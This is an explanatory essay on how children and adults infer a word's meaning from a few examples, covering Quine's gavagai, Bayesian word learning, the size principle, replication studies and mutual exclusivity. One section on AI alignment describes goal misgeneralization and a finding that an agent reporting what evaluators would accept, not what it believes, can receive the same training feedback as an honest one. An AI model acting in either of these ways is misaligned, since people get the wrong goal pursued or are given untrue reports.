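# How learners infer the intended meaning of a concept from a few examples, and what this offers AI alignment

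## Why a few examples never settle a meaning

People teach most words, and many rules and goals, by example. A parent points at a dog and says "dog"; a manager hands a new employee two or three finished reports and asks for more like them. The learner then has to extend the examples to cases the teacher never mentioned. Philosophers and psychologists have spent decades studying how learners do this, mostly with words. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because engineers convey goals to machines largely through examples and feedback.

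In the standard example, given in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), a child learning English hears an adult say "dog" while Max, a particular Dalmatian, runs past. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, all animals, Max alone, spotted things, running things, undetached dog parts, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. *Bayesian inference in word learning* (Perfors, 2014) adds furry animals 93 million miles from the sun. Each candidate meaning is a hypothesis, and we can treat it as the set of things the word would cover. The set the word actually covers is its extension. All of these hypotheses fit what the child has seen, and so do infinitely many others. Yet 2- and 3-year-olds often get the extension roughly right after a few examples, usually without systematic evidence of what the word doesn't cover.

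### Quine's rabbit

The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, whose *Word and Object* (1960) considers a linguist translating a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs by, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's existence, to undetached parts of rabbits, to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or to the abstract property of rabbithood. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one. The linguist could touch the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but Quine replies that the linguist must already have translated the native expression for "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same rabbit" (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,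 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Quine thought that meaning is hard to discover and also that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. Psychologists need only the first claim. Noam Chomsky objected to the second that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including theories in physics, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off than physics, because rival translations would remain open even to someone who had settled on a complete theory of nature. His reply assumes that physical facts determine all other facts, and that the physical facts relevant to language are facts about observable behaviour. A reader who rejects either assumption can accept the rabbit example and still believe in determinate meanings.

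This dispute matters little to a child learning "dog". Adults would use "gavagai" on exactly the same occasions whether it meant rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, so their behaviour can't show which it means. In contrast, their behaviour can eventually show the child whether "dog" means all dogs or only Dalmatians, because adults will call a poodle a "dog" but not a "Dalmatian". But the child has seen only a few of the relevant cases and has to use the word before seeing the rest.

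### Which object, and how far beyond it

Learning a word involves two separate tasks. The learner has to find out which object or event the speaker is talking about, the problem of reference, and how far the word extends beyond it, the problem of generalization. *Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) describes a child who knows that an adult means the dog and not the dishwasher, but still does not know whether the word covers pets, poodles, mammals or only this one animal.

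The distinction is sharper for verbs. *Seeking Meaning* (Chen, Zhang and Yu, 2025) calls the two tasks word-referent mapping and word-meaning mapping, and describes a mother who moves part of a toy dog while repeating an unfamiliar word. Even if the listener knows that the word refers to her action, it could mean touching, holding, moving, or moving a part of a toy in a specific way. Hearing the rest of the sentence, "I can … its tail", narrows the options to a few, such as "move" and "shake", but doesn't settle which is right. And when one person runs after another, "chase" and "flee" describe the same event. Chen and colleagues point out that most experiments on how people gather evidence about a word across several scenes test only whether learners find the right referent. Success in these experiments is not evidence that learners also drew the word's boundary in the right place.

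Boundaries are hard to find partly because categories nest inside one another. Psychologists distinguish three levels: subordinate (Dalmatians), basic (dogs) and superordinate (animals). People are most likely to use the basic-level name for an object shown by itself, so most adults who see Max, a Dalmatian, say "dog". Basic-level categories are intermediate in size and do best on many measures of usefulness. Max belongs to all three categories, so a learner who hears a new word for him cannot tell which one it means. Seeing three more Dalmatians with the same label does not rule out any of the three, since they are also dogs and animals. A poodle with the same label would rule out "Dalmatian", but no example of what a word covers can rule out a broader category that contains everything the word covers.

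If a learner assumes that new words name basic-level categories, they will get "dog" right but "Dalmatian" and "animal" wrong, as Xu and Tenenbaum note. The assumption also doesn't help when categories cut across each other, as when the same object is both a table and a piece of wood.

### Ranking the meanings that remain

Where examples cannot eliminate enough hypotheses, a learner can still rank the ones that are left. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the way to do it. The learner starts with a hypothesis space, meaning all the candidate meanings that it considers at all. Each hypothesis *h* has a prior, p(*h*), which is how probable the learner holds it before seeing any example. The likelihood, p(*X* | *h*), is how probable the observed examples *X* would be if *h* were the true meaning. The posterior, p(*h* | *X*), is how probable the hypothesis is once the examples are in:

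$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\, p(h')}$$

The numerator multiplies likelihood by prior. The denominator adds up that product for every hypothesis in the space, so the posteriors total 1. To decide whether the word applies to a new object, the learner adds the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include that object. If most of the probability lies on meanings that cover poodles, the learner will probably use the new word for a poodle.

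Xu and Tenenbaum offer this as an account of what a rational learner should conclude, without claiming that it describes the steps a child's mind goes through. Caplan wants to explain those steps too. Comparing every hypothesis with every example takes a lot of computation, so he argues that learners build a candidate meaning as the examples arrive and revise it only where they must. The two accounts differ on mechanism, but both require the learner to bring something that the examples do not contain. The Bayesian account has the advantage of making clear exactly where that enters.

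### No generalization without a bias

A learner with no expectations about meanings would treat every set of objects as equally likely to be what a new word covers. If the world contains only Max, a second Dalmatian, a poodle and a cat, there are fifteen possible non-empty sets. An adult now calls Max a "fep", and eight of the fifteen sets include Max. If the adult picked Max at random from the things that "fep" covers, the probability of picking him from a set of *K* animals that includes him is 1/*K*. That probability is 1 for the set containing only Max, 1/2 for each pair that includes him, 1/3 for each trio and 1/4 for the full set. Because the priors are equal, the set with the highest likelihood also has the highest posterior, so the learner's best hypothesis is that "fep" means Max and nothing else, with a posterior of about 27%. Xu and Tenenbaum state the general point that, with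 equal priors over all subsets, the best hypothesis is always the one that contains only the examples.

Adding up the posteriors of all eight sets does not help this learner. The probability that "fep" also covers the second Dalmatian is 38%, the same as the probability that it covers the cat. If the adult then calls the second Dalmatian a fep, the leading hypothesis becomes "these two animals only", at 47%, and the poodle and the cat are still equally likely to be feps.

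Another learner considers only three meanings (Dalmatians, dogs and animals) and initially treats them as equally probable. After one example, Max, the two learners compare as follows.

| Does "fep" also cover… | Learner who considers all 15 sets | Learner who considers three categories |
|---|---|---|
| the second Dalmatian? | 38% | 100% |
| the poodle? | 38% | 54% |
| the cat? | 38% | 23% |

The learner with three categories generalizes sensibly because it ignores twelve of the fifteen sets. But it could never discover that "fep" is Max's own name, because that meaning has a prior of zero, which no number of examples can raise. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the examples equally well. A restricted hypothesis space is one kind, and unequal priors within the space are another.

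The same result holds beyond word learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) asks the reader to guess an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Almost everyone will guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0. A learner who started with equal probabilities for all rules would therefore learn nothing about 0 from the observations. Preferring simple rules does not by itself settle the answer. A cubic formula that fits the same three observations turns 0 into 9, and one can define a family of 361 rules that includes it and is as small as the family of straight lines.

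Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience alone cannot teach us which rules to expect, because the step from past problems to the next one is itself a generalization, and the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Creatures are born with every possible rule in equal numbers, and each day only those whose rule gives the correct answer to one test survive. After three days the survivors have passed three tests, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Children may well learn many of their biases about words, but they need some preference before that learning can begin.

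The theorem shows that a learner needs a bias that suits the problems it will meet. It does not show that all biases work equally well in the actual world, because it counts every possible rule equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Having a suitable bias may be easier than it sounds when learning words, because the people who made them see, group and need things much as the child does. A child whose hunches resemble theirs will tend to guess right. Quine noticed that the linguist in his story relies on the same similarity, since the linguist who writes down "rabbit" assumes that the native is enough like us to have a short word for whole rabbits.

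### Goals, and what "intended" means

AI systems face the same kind of ambiguity in training, and we can't assume that their biases resemble ours. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a cow detector that has only seen cows in grassy fields, and so may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. The ambiguity can also concern what a system tries to bring about. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded simulated agents for reaching an object such as a red cross in a maze. That reward fits both "go to red things" and "go to crosses", so it doesn't determine what the agent should do when a maze holds a red ring and a black cross. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent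 Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that reports what human evaluators would accept can receive identical feedback throughout training, even if the feedback is always correct. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents therefore cannot guarantee the honest one. This indifference plays the same role as equal priors in the example of the four animals, so developers who want the honest agent have to introduce a preference for it.

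The intended generalization is the one the teacher had in mind when giving the examples. A parent and a Dalmatian breeder could both point at Max, the parent meaning "dog" and the breeder meaning "Dalmatian", and a learner who saw only the pointing could not tell which meaning was intended.

The teacher's intention may also be vague. Perfors observes that even adults do not fully agree on the exact meaning of most words, and a parent who teaches "dog" has probably never decided whether the word covers a wolf hybrid. Goals are often vaguer still. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car, which people want to "drive safely and comfortably", and add that nobody knows how to express this fully as a loss function, the numerical measure of error that training reduces. Sometimes people know what they want but cannot explain it. Passengers may know which of two rides they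 prefer without being able to say why, and a learner can still get their preference right or wrong. In other cases nobody has decided how much comfort to give up for how much safety, so there is no intention yet for a learner to recover. Experiments on word learning mostly use clear cases on which adults agree, such as poodles and cats, so they offer little guidance about what a learner should do when the teacher has not decided.

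## The size principle and the evidence for it

If a learner hears "fep" applied to one Dalmatian and then to three more, the word could still mean "dog" or "animal", but "Dalmatian" now seems more likely. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be odd for all four examples to be the same breed, which Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. This should lead people to apply a new word to fewer things after several similar examples than after one, which psychologists call the suspicious-coincidence effect. Whether the four Dalmatians are evidence for the narrower meaning depends on how someone chose them.

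### Strong and weak sampling

A speaker who picks at random from the *K* objects that a word covers has, as before, a 1/*K* chance of picking any particular one. If the speaker picks *n* times, independently and with repeats allowed, the probability of any particular series of examples is 1/*K* multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives the likelihood of a hypothesis *h*:

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n} \text{ if } h \text{ includes all the examples, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

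Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If there were 50 times as many dogs as Dalmatians, one Dalmatian would favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by a factor of 50, two by 2,500 and three by 125,000. When Xu and Tenenbaum model people's answers, they instead measure the size of a category by how dissimilar people judge its members to be, and on their scale the broadest category is at most 21 times as large as the narrowest.

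The derivation assumes strong sampling, in which the speaker draws examples at random from the things the concept covers. Under weak sampling, someone picks objects without regard to the concept and only then says whether the word applies. A parent who names whatever walks past is doing something close to weak sampling. The chance that three Dalmatians walk past is the same whatever "fep" means, since the meaning affects only what the parent says about them. Every hypothesis that includes all three animals therefore gets the same likelihood regardless of its size, and seeing more Dalmatians does not favor the smaller hypotheses. People seem to take the sampling process into account, since both adults and preschoolers generalize more broadly when the learner has picked the extra examples than when the teacher has.

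The distinction applies to goals as well as words. Suppose a manager gives a new employee three short reports to imitate. The length of these same three reports is evidence that long reports are unwelcome if the manager drew them at random from everything that would count as a good report, but not if the manager picked up the three nearest reports and then checked that each was good enough.

In symbols, the rule for deciding whether a new object *y* belongs to the concept *C*, which adds the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it, is:

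$$p(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, y} p(h \mid X)$$

This is an average over hypotheses, weighted by their probability. A learner that uses it never has to commit to a single meaning, and its answers reflect how uncertain it is about which meaning is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a world has 8 animals, of which 4 are dogs, and 2 of those dogs are Dalmatians. A learner considers three meanings for the word "fep" and gives "Dalmatian" a prior probability of 0.2, "dog" 0.6 and "animal" 0.2.

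After one Dalmatian the likelihoods are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.1, 0.15 and 0.025, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.275, gives posteriors of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. A poodle is a fep if the word means "dog" or "animal", so the chance that a poodle is a fep is 0.55 + 0.09, or about 0.64. After three Dalmatians the likelihoods are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512, and the same steps lower the chance to 0.28.

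| Dalmatians called "fep" | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" | Chance that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The hypothesis "dog" starts out three times as probable as "Dalmatian". The dog category is twice as large, so each Dalmatian the learner sees halves that ratio, to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. Under weak sampling, the ratio would stay at 3 and the probability that the concept includes the poodle would stay at 0.8, however many Dalmatians the learner saw.

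The same rule can also make a learner more confident of a broader meaning. If the three examples are dogs of different breeds, the probability of "Dalmatian" drops to zero because it no longer fits, and the probability of "dog" rises to 0.96. The chance that a cat is a fep falls to 0.04, from 0.09 after one Dalmatian.

### What adults and children did

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 students at MIT and Stanford. The students had to help a puppet who spoke a different language get the objects he wanted. On each of 12 trials, they saw photographs of one or three examples of a new word, then clicked on every picture in an array of 24 that they thought the word applied to. When the example was a Dalmatian, the array held two more Dalmatians, two other dogs (a Labrador and a basset hound), four other animals (a cat, a bee, a seal and a bear) and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The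 three examples were sometimes all Dalmatians, sometimes three different dogs and sometimes three different animals, such as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig. The other trials used peppers or trucks instead of dogs.

After one example, the students chose 76% of the basic-level matches, such as the Labrador. After three examples from the same subordinate category, they chose 16%. They had not become less willing to click overall, because they chose 96% of the subordinate matches after one example and 95% after three. They almost never chose anything from the wrong domain.

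Two further experiments used toys with 36 children each, aged three and a half to five. Each child saw either one or three examples of each word. In Experiment 2, the children picked toys from the whole array of 24. They chose 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 13% after three similar ones. Their choices were noisy, and many picked few toys of any kind. Xu and Tenenbaum suspected that the task was too demanding and that some children found the Dalmatians unusually interesting, because the toys came from a line based on a popular animated film.

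Another weakness of Experiment 2 was that children who saw three examples also heard the word three times as often, so they might have been responding to repetition. In Experiment 3, the experimenter named one toy three times in one condition and three toys once each in the other. She also replaced the Dalmatians with terriers, and instead of letting the children search the array, she held up ten toys one at a time and asked, "Is this a fep?" Children accepted 40% of the basic-level matches after hearing the word three times for one toy, but only 6% after hearing it once for each of three similar toys, so repetition alone could not explain the difference.

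| Share of basic-level matches chosen | One example | Three from one subordinate category | Three from one basic category | Three from one superordinate category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (Experiment 1) | 76% | 16% | 91% | 91% |
| Children (Experiment 2) | 31% | 13% | 47% | 53% |
| Children (Experiment 3) | 40% | 6% | 75% | 88% |

Xu and Tenenbaum doubt that the children translated "fep" into a word they already had, although all the categories were familiar. Only about half of the 4-year-olds in an earlier study knew the word "animal", and some of the narrow categories, such as yellow trucks, have no name of their own. Xu and Tenenbaum also caution that a child could give the same answers by treating a word as covering a narrow or a wide range of similar-looking things, without knowing that terriers are a kind of dog. After seeing three different animals, the children in Experiment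 3 accepted 62% of the remaining animals, compared with 87% for adults, which may mean that the children's broad categories were less settled.

### Why elimination and association do not predict the narrowing

Before this work, most theories of word learning belonged to one of two families. One was hypothesis elimination, in which the learner discards meanings that conflict with the examples. Any meaning that fits one Dalmatian also fits three, so seeing two more should not change the learner's beliefs. Adding a rule that the learner always picks the smallest category that fits, which linguists call the subset principle, gives the right answer after three Dalmatians. It gives the wrong answer after one, when adults choose most of the other dogs too. A rule that the learner picks the basic-level category, "dog", works after one Dalmatian but fails after three. To cover both cases, a theorist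 would need one rule for single examples and another for several, with no reason for the switch.

An associative learner tracks how often a word occurs with particular features. Every Dalmatian has the features of both Dalmatians and dogs, so "fep" correlates perfectly with both sets of features after three examples, just as it did after one. Xu and Tenenbaum simulated a simple associative network and two models that judge a new object by its similarity to the examples. After one example, generalization fell off gradually in all three, much as it does in people, but none of them narrowed properly after three examples. Xu and Tenenbaum concede that one could build the size principle into a network, for instance by making it learn faster from more specific features. So their argument counts only against learning from correlations alone, and a neural network might still narrow as people do.

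Their own model needs more than the size principle to match the data. They asked the adults to rate how similar pairs of objects were, and used the ratings to sort the objects into a tree of nested categories, each of which became a hypothesis. One category, dogs with large white patches, was slightly smaller than the category of all dogs, so the size principle alone would rank it higher whenever the examples happened to have white patches. The model avoids this by giving higher priors to categories that stand out clearly from their surroundings. The prior for "dog" was nearly six times that for "dog with white patches".

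Removing parts of the model shows what each contributes. Without the size principle, the model generalizes in a graded way after one example, but its generalization does not sharpen after three. A version that keeps the size principle but uses only the most probable hypothesis sharpens correctly after three examples, but its generalization after one is all-or-none. This version also treats three different dogs the same as one Dalmatian, because "dog" is the most probable hypothesis in both cases. Adults, by contrast, raised their basic-level choices from 76% to 91%.

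The principle also applies when categories overlap without one containing the other. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell, who showed people a solid piece of unfamiliar material with a complicated, irregular shape and asked whether they would call it "a blicket" or "some blicket". People tended to choose "some blicket", treating the word as the name of a substance. After seeing several identical pieces, they switched to "a blicket", the name of a kind of object. If the word named a substance, it would be a strange coincidence for every piece to have the same odd shape. To explain this result with the size principle, Xu and Tenenbaum have to assume that people distinguish more shapes than materials, which makes each shape category smaller than each material category. The assumption is plausible for English speakers, but Xu and Tenenbaum introduced it to explain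 a result that was already known.

### The basic-level preference

The children narrowed their use of the words as the adults did, but after one example they chose only 31% or 40% of the basic-level matches, while the adults chose 76%. The model's fit reflects this difference. To fit the adults closely, Xu and Tenenbaum had to multiply the priors of the basic-level categories by ten, which raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99. The same change made the fit slightly worse for the children, lowering the correlation from 0.91 to 0.89.

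They suggest that the adult preference may be a convention that people learn over years of using words. Adults mostly use basic-level names, although the vocabulary contains more names for subordinate categories. A learner who expects new words to be basic-level is relying on how often people use such names.

If this is right, a few well-chosen examples could teach young children either "Dalmatian" or "animal", because they have no initial basic-level rule to overcome. Xu and Tenenbaum offer several reasons why early vocabularies are still full of basic-level names. Adults rarely use the other names with children, and the examples that would identify a narrow or broad category come at different times, so a child may forget the earlier ones before seeing the rest.

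The strength of the preference also depends on the object. Caplan cites earlier work in which the difference between one and several examples was about 50 percentage points for Dalmatians but only 10 points or zero for goldfish and monarch butterflies. He attributes this to how typical each example is of its broader class. The size of the effect in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments therefore depends partly on their choice of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

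### Examples that appear one at a time

The likelihood in the size principle depends on how many examples there are, not on when they appear, so three Dalmatians shown one at a time should narrow a word's meaning as much as three shown together. *Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer et al., 2011) tested this in three experiments with 58 adults and proposed another explanation. When similar things are next to each other, people compare them closely and remember the details they share. Someone who sees three green peppers together may notice a dark green patch near each stem and then reject any pepper without one. On this account, the narrowing comes from comparison and requires no calculation of probabilities.

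Spencer and colleagues found the effect when they showed the examples side by side. People chose 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three. The effect reversed when they showed the three examples one at a time, for a second each, and repeated the series once before the test pictures. People then chose 31% after one example and 53% after three. Perhaps they had not noticed that they were seeing three different dogs. To make the differences easier to spot, Spencer and colleagues showed six examples in quick succession at the same place on the screen. People chose 40% of the matches after one example and 52% after six, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the worked example above, by contrast, a poodle has a 4% chance of being a fep after six Dalmatians.

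This is a serious challenge, because children outside the laboratory mostly see dogs one at a time. If the effect appeared only when examples were shown side by side, it would explain little about how people learn a word like "Dalmatian".

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noted that the two sets of experiments differed in more than timing. Xu and Tenenbaum always showed adults the single examples first, while Spencer and colleagues, in their experiments with successive examples, showed the sets of three or six first. The studies also differed in whether the same new word appeared in both conditions and in how they grouped the trials. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments that combined these features in different ways, with 50 adults in each. The table gives their effect sizes, measured as the difference between one and three examples in standard deviations. Positive numbers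 indicate the narrowing that Xu and Tenenbaum predict. Each cell covers three experiments.

| | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples side by side | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

They reproduced both of the earlier results, including the reversal, but found that the effect depended almost entirely on the order of the trials. It was large when the single examples came first, even if the sets of three appeared one item at a time, and it vanished or reversed when the sets of three came first. A combined analysis of all of the three teams' 19 experiments confirmed that order predicted the size of the effect and that timing, on average, did not reliably predict it.

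Spencer and colleagues had checked whether order mattered in two supplementary experiments and concluded that it did not. In hindsight, their figures suggest that it did. When people saw the sets of three first, they chose only 25% and 16% of the basic-level matches after a single example, compared with 48% in the main experiment. This left little room for three examples to narrow the word's meaning further.

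Lewis and Frank use the size principle itself to explain why order matters. Someone who has just seen three Dalmatians may treat the next single Dalmatian as a fourth example. In the worked example, a fourth Dalmatian lowers the chance for the poodle from 0.28 to 0.16, so the later trial should produce slightly narrower answers than the earlier one, which would look like a reversal. However, it made no difference whether the single Dalmatian had the same name as the earlier three. This is a problem for their explanation because people normally expect different words to have different meanings, so a Dalmatian called a "dax" should not count as a fourth fep. Lewis and Frank reply that participants may not have paid attention to the words, which they did not need to remember. They also cannot firmly explain why the reversal was clearest when examples appeared one at a time.

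Trial order also complicates Xu and Tenenbaum's adult result, because a drop from the first trials to later ones could come from practice instead of the number of examples. Two facts make practice a less likely explanation. The same adults chose 91% of the basic-level matches when the three examples were different dogs, so they had not fallen into a habit of narrow answers. Each child in Experiments 2 and 3 saw either one example on every trial or three on every trial.

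Caplan reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data, looking separately at the first block of trials, before any earlier trial could affect the answers. In that block, people generalized much more narrowly from three similar examples than from one, and more broadly when they saw examples in succession than when they saw them together. The coefficient for the number of examples was more than four times as large as the one for timing, and he found no sign that one effect depended on the other. In the later block, neither made a difference, because people gave narrow answers in every condition. Caplan suggests that they had by then learned what kinds of contrast the task involved. This explanation fits the finding about the words better than Lewis and Frank's, since it does not require people to pool examples that have different names.

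The effect of the number of examples is large enough that most objections to the analysis would not overturn it. The effect of timing is less certain, because every participant in a given experiment saw examples with the same timing. The comparison is therefore between two sets of 6 experiments, and any other difference between the sets could contribute to the result. Spencer and colleagues did find a larger effect in the same direction.

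### Children who know more categories

The size principle can narrow a word only to a category that the learner already considers. If a child doesn't distinguish Labradors from other dogs, hearing a new word for three Labradors can't lead the child to conclude that it means only Labradors. The effect should therefore grow as children learn more categories. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) confirmed with 1,000 simulated children that Xu and Tenenbaum's model predicts this, and then tested the prediction on real children.

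They repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's Experiment 3 with 41 children, using Labradors as the narrow dog category. Meanwhile, a parent marked on a questionnaire which category names the child knew for each of 30 of the toys. The child's score was the number of toys for which the child knew the narrowest category on the form. Across all the children, the effect was weak. The difference was less than half of what Xu and Tenenbaum had found, and it reached the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test.

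Jenkins and colleagues then divided the children at the median score. Those who knew fewer categories accepted 26% of the basic-level matches after one example and none after three. Those who knew more showed no difference between the conditions. Some children may have taken the three Labradors for the same toy, so in a second experiment the researchers put ribbons on two of them. The pattern was the same: children with low scores accepted 26% of the matches after one example and 6% after three, while children with high scores accepted 25% and 35%, a rise that chance could explain.

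The model predicts the opposite. When Jenkins and colleagues gave it each child's own set of known categories, it predicted a larger effect for children with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.82. Changing the strength of the basic-level bias did not fix this, and neither did using categories based on children's own judgments of similarity, which they collected by asking children to place similar toys close together on a table. Because adults show the effect, Jenkins and colleagues propose that it follows a U-shaped course, present at first, lost as children learn more categories, and later regained. They suggest that a model combining Bayesian inference with children's knowledge of how words are formed might explain this.

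The evidence for the U shape is thin. Dividing 41 children by score and condition leaves about ten in each group, and the second experiment reused the one-example group from the first, so the two experiments are not independent. The scores did not correlate with the children's ages, so it is uncertain whether they track a stage of development. Still, the result appeared twice in the direction that Xu and Tenenbaum's model rules out. It is better evidence against the model's account of children's knowledge than for any particular alternative, since a child might know a category and still not think of it as a possible meaning for a new word.

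### Narrowing without a comparison of all hypotheses

Caplan's alternative, the Naïve Generalization Model, would produce both the narrowing and the effect of timing. In this model, learners build one meaning and revise it only where they must. They form the meaning from the features of whatever is in view, and more noticeable features enter it more strongly. To judge a new object, the learner adds up the strengths of the features in the meaning that the object lacks. The word applies if the total is below a cutoff.

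In an example adapted from Caplan, a learner sees one Dalmatian and forms a meaning in which the features peculiar to Dalmatians have a strength of 0.3, those of dogs in general 0.8 and those of animals in general 0.3. The cutoff is 0.8. A poodle lacks only the Dalmatian features, so its missing features total 0.3 and the learner accepts it. A bee also lacks the dog features, so its total is 1.1 and the learner rejects it. Now suppose the learner sees three Dalmatians together. Strengths add up across objects in view, to a maximum of 1, so the Dalmatian features reach 0.9. The poodle's total is now also 0.9, which is above the cutoff, so the learner rejects it.

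When the Dalmatians appear one at a time, the learner forms a meaning from the first and checks each later one against it. All of them fit, so the learner grows more confident in that broad meaning without changing it. Caplan argues that learners have limited memory, so once an example is gone, they can consult only the meaning they have formed and can't go back to compare the examples.

Caplan ran the model with 1,024 combinations of settings, and both effects appeared with every one. After he tuned the model on three of Spencer and colleagues' seven conditions, its predictions for all seven differed from people's choices by about 5 percentage points on average. Most predictions fell within one standard deviation of the human result, but this is an easy test to pass because people varied so much in these experiments. The model also doesn't explain the basic-level preference, which Caplan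 built in by making some features more noticeable from the start.

Caplan's own reanalysis raises a larger problem for the model. In the model, later examples that fit a meaning leave it unchanged, so three Dalmatians shown one at a time should produce answers about as broad as one Dalmatian does. Spencer and colleagues found roughly this, and Caplan tuned the model to their data. But in Lewis and Frank's larger data set, he found that three examples narrowed the word's meaning substantially even when shown one at a time. To explain this, the model would need a way for later examples to narrow a meaning they already fit, which the size principle provides.

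Similarity alone does not seem to be enough either. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, returned to Lewis and Frank's photographs and used eight trained image-recognition networks to measure how far each test picture was from the average of the examples. For all eight networks, people were less likely to extend a word to more distant pictures. But distance did not account for how the mix of examples affected their choices. They chose 1.1% of the other animals after three examples from one subordinate category and 77.5% after three different animals, although the average distances had changed only modestly. Vera found no single cutoff on any network that reproduced the change in adults' choices between narrow and broad examples, though the best came within about ten percentage points. This counts against a simple similarity rule but does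 not specifically support the size principle. Three different animals rule out "Dalmatian" and "dog", so a learner who only eliminated hypotheses would also broaden the word.

The suspicious-coincidence effect is well supported as a description of what adults do. Three teams found that adults narrow a word's meaning after seeing several similar examples together, and Lewis and Frank's data show the same for examples shown in succession. The exponential part of the size principle has much weaker support. Most of these experiments compare one example with three, so their results fit any rule under which three examples count for more than one. Only Spencer and colleagues tested more than three, and their result with six examples went against the prediction, although participants saw the sets of six first and in rapid succession. An experiment that gave separate groups two, three, four or six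 examples would show how quickly people narrow a word's meaning as the number of examples grows.

Researchers still dispute the mechanism. Xu and Tenenbaum make no claim about the steps a mind goes through, so they can accept that people reach similar conclusions with less computation. Caplan, like Spencer and colleagues, answers that an account of what learners conclude has to connect with how they reach that conclusion, because timing and memory also affect it. A Bayesian could allow for this by assuming that people forget some examples or treat examples in quick succession as not fully independent, but Spencer and colleagues saw no reason why their participants would have doubted the examples' independence.

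An engineer who wants a machine to learn from a few examples can use the size principle whether or not children do. But the principle is only as reliable as its assumption about sampling. Suppose "fep" means "dog", and the learner has seen six Dalmatians because the neighbours breed them. In the worked example, a learner who assumes strong sampling will be 96% sure that "fep" means "Dalmatian", and each additional Dalmatian will increase its confidence in that wrong meaning.

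## Biases about what words can mean, and how children acquire them

The candidate meanings in Xu and Tenenbaum's model were all categories of similar things, so they didn't include "tail", "spotted" or "dogs and their food". Children do have to rule out such meanings, and since the 1980s psychologists have described several biases that would help. In Bayesian terms, these biases belong in the prior. A bias that helps a child learn one word can make another harder to learn.

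### Whole objects, and one name for each

When an adult points at something and says a new word, children usually take the word to name the whole object rather than a part of it, its colour or its material. Hollich, Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek found in 2007 that children as young as 12 months do this even when one part of the object stands out. This whole-object bias rules out many possible meanings of "dog" at once, but children must sometimes override it to learn words for parts and colours, such as "tail" and "turquoise".

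Markman and Wachtel (1988), in *Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words*, proposed that children get past this obstacle with a second bias, mutual exclusivity, which is the initial assumption that each object has only one name. They showed 3- and 4-year-olds two objects, only one of which the children could name, and asked for one of them with a nonsense word. The children tended to choose the object they could not name. In another experiment, children heard a new word, saw a picture, and had to say whether the word meant the whole object or a part of it. They chose the part on 20% of trials when they did not know the object, as with a lung, and on 57% when they did, as with a fish. Knowing the word "fish" made them less willing to accept "dorsal fin" as another name for the whole animal. Still, 57% is little better than guessing between two options, so mutual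 exclusivity weakened the whole-object bias but did not reliably lead children to the right answer.

The preference for the unnamed object is one of the sturdier findings about word learning. In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) combined 146 results from 48 papers and found an average effect of 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The effect grows with age, and experience with language seems to be one reason. When Lewis and colleagues tested 154 two- and three-year-olds, vocabulary size predicted how often a child chose the unnamed object, and age did not reliably improve the prediction. Children learning several languages show a weaker effect, averaging 0.57, and the margin of error includes zero. This makes sense if children learn the one-name rule from what they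 hear, since most things in a bilingual home have two names. But the comparison includes only 12 results from multilingual children, and after allowing for age the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

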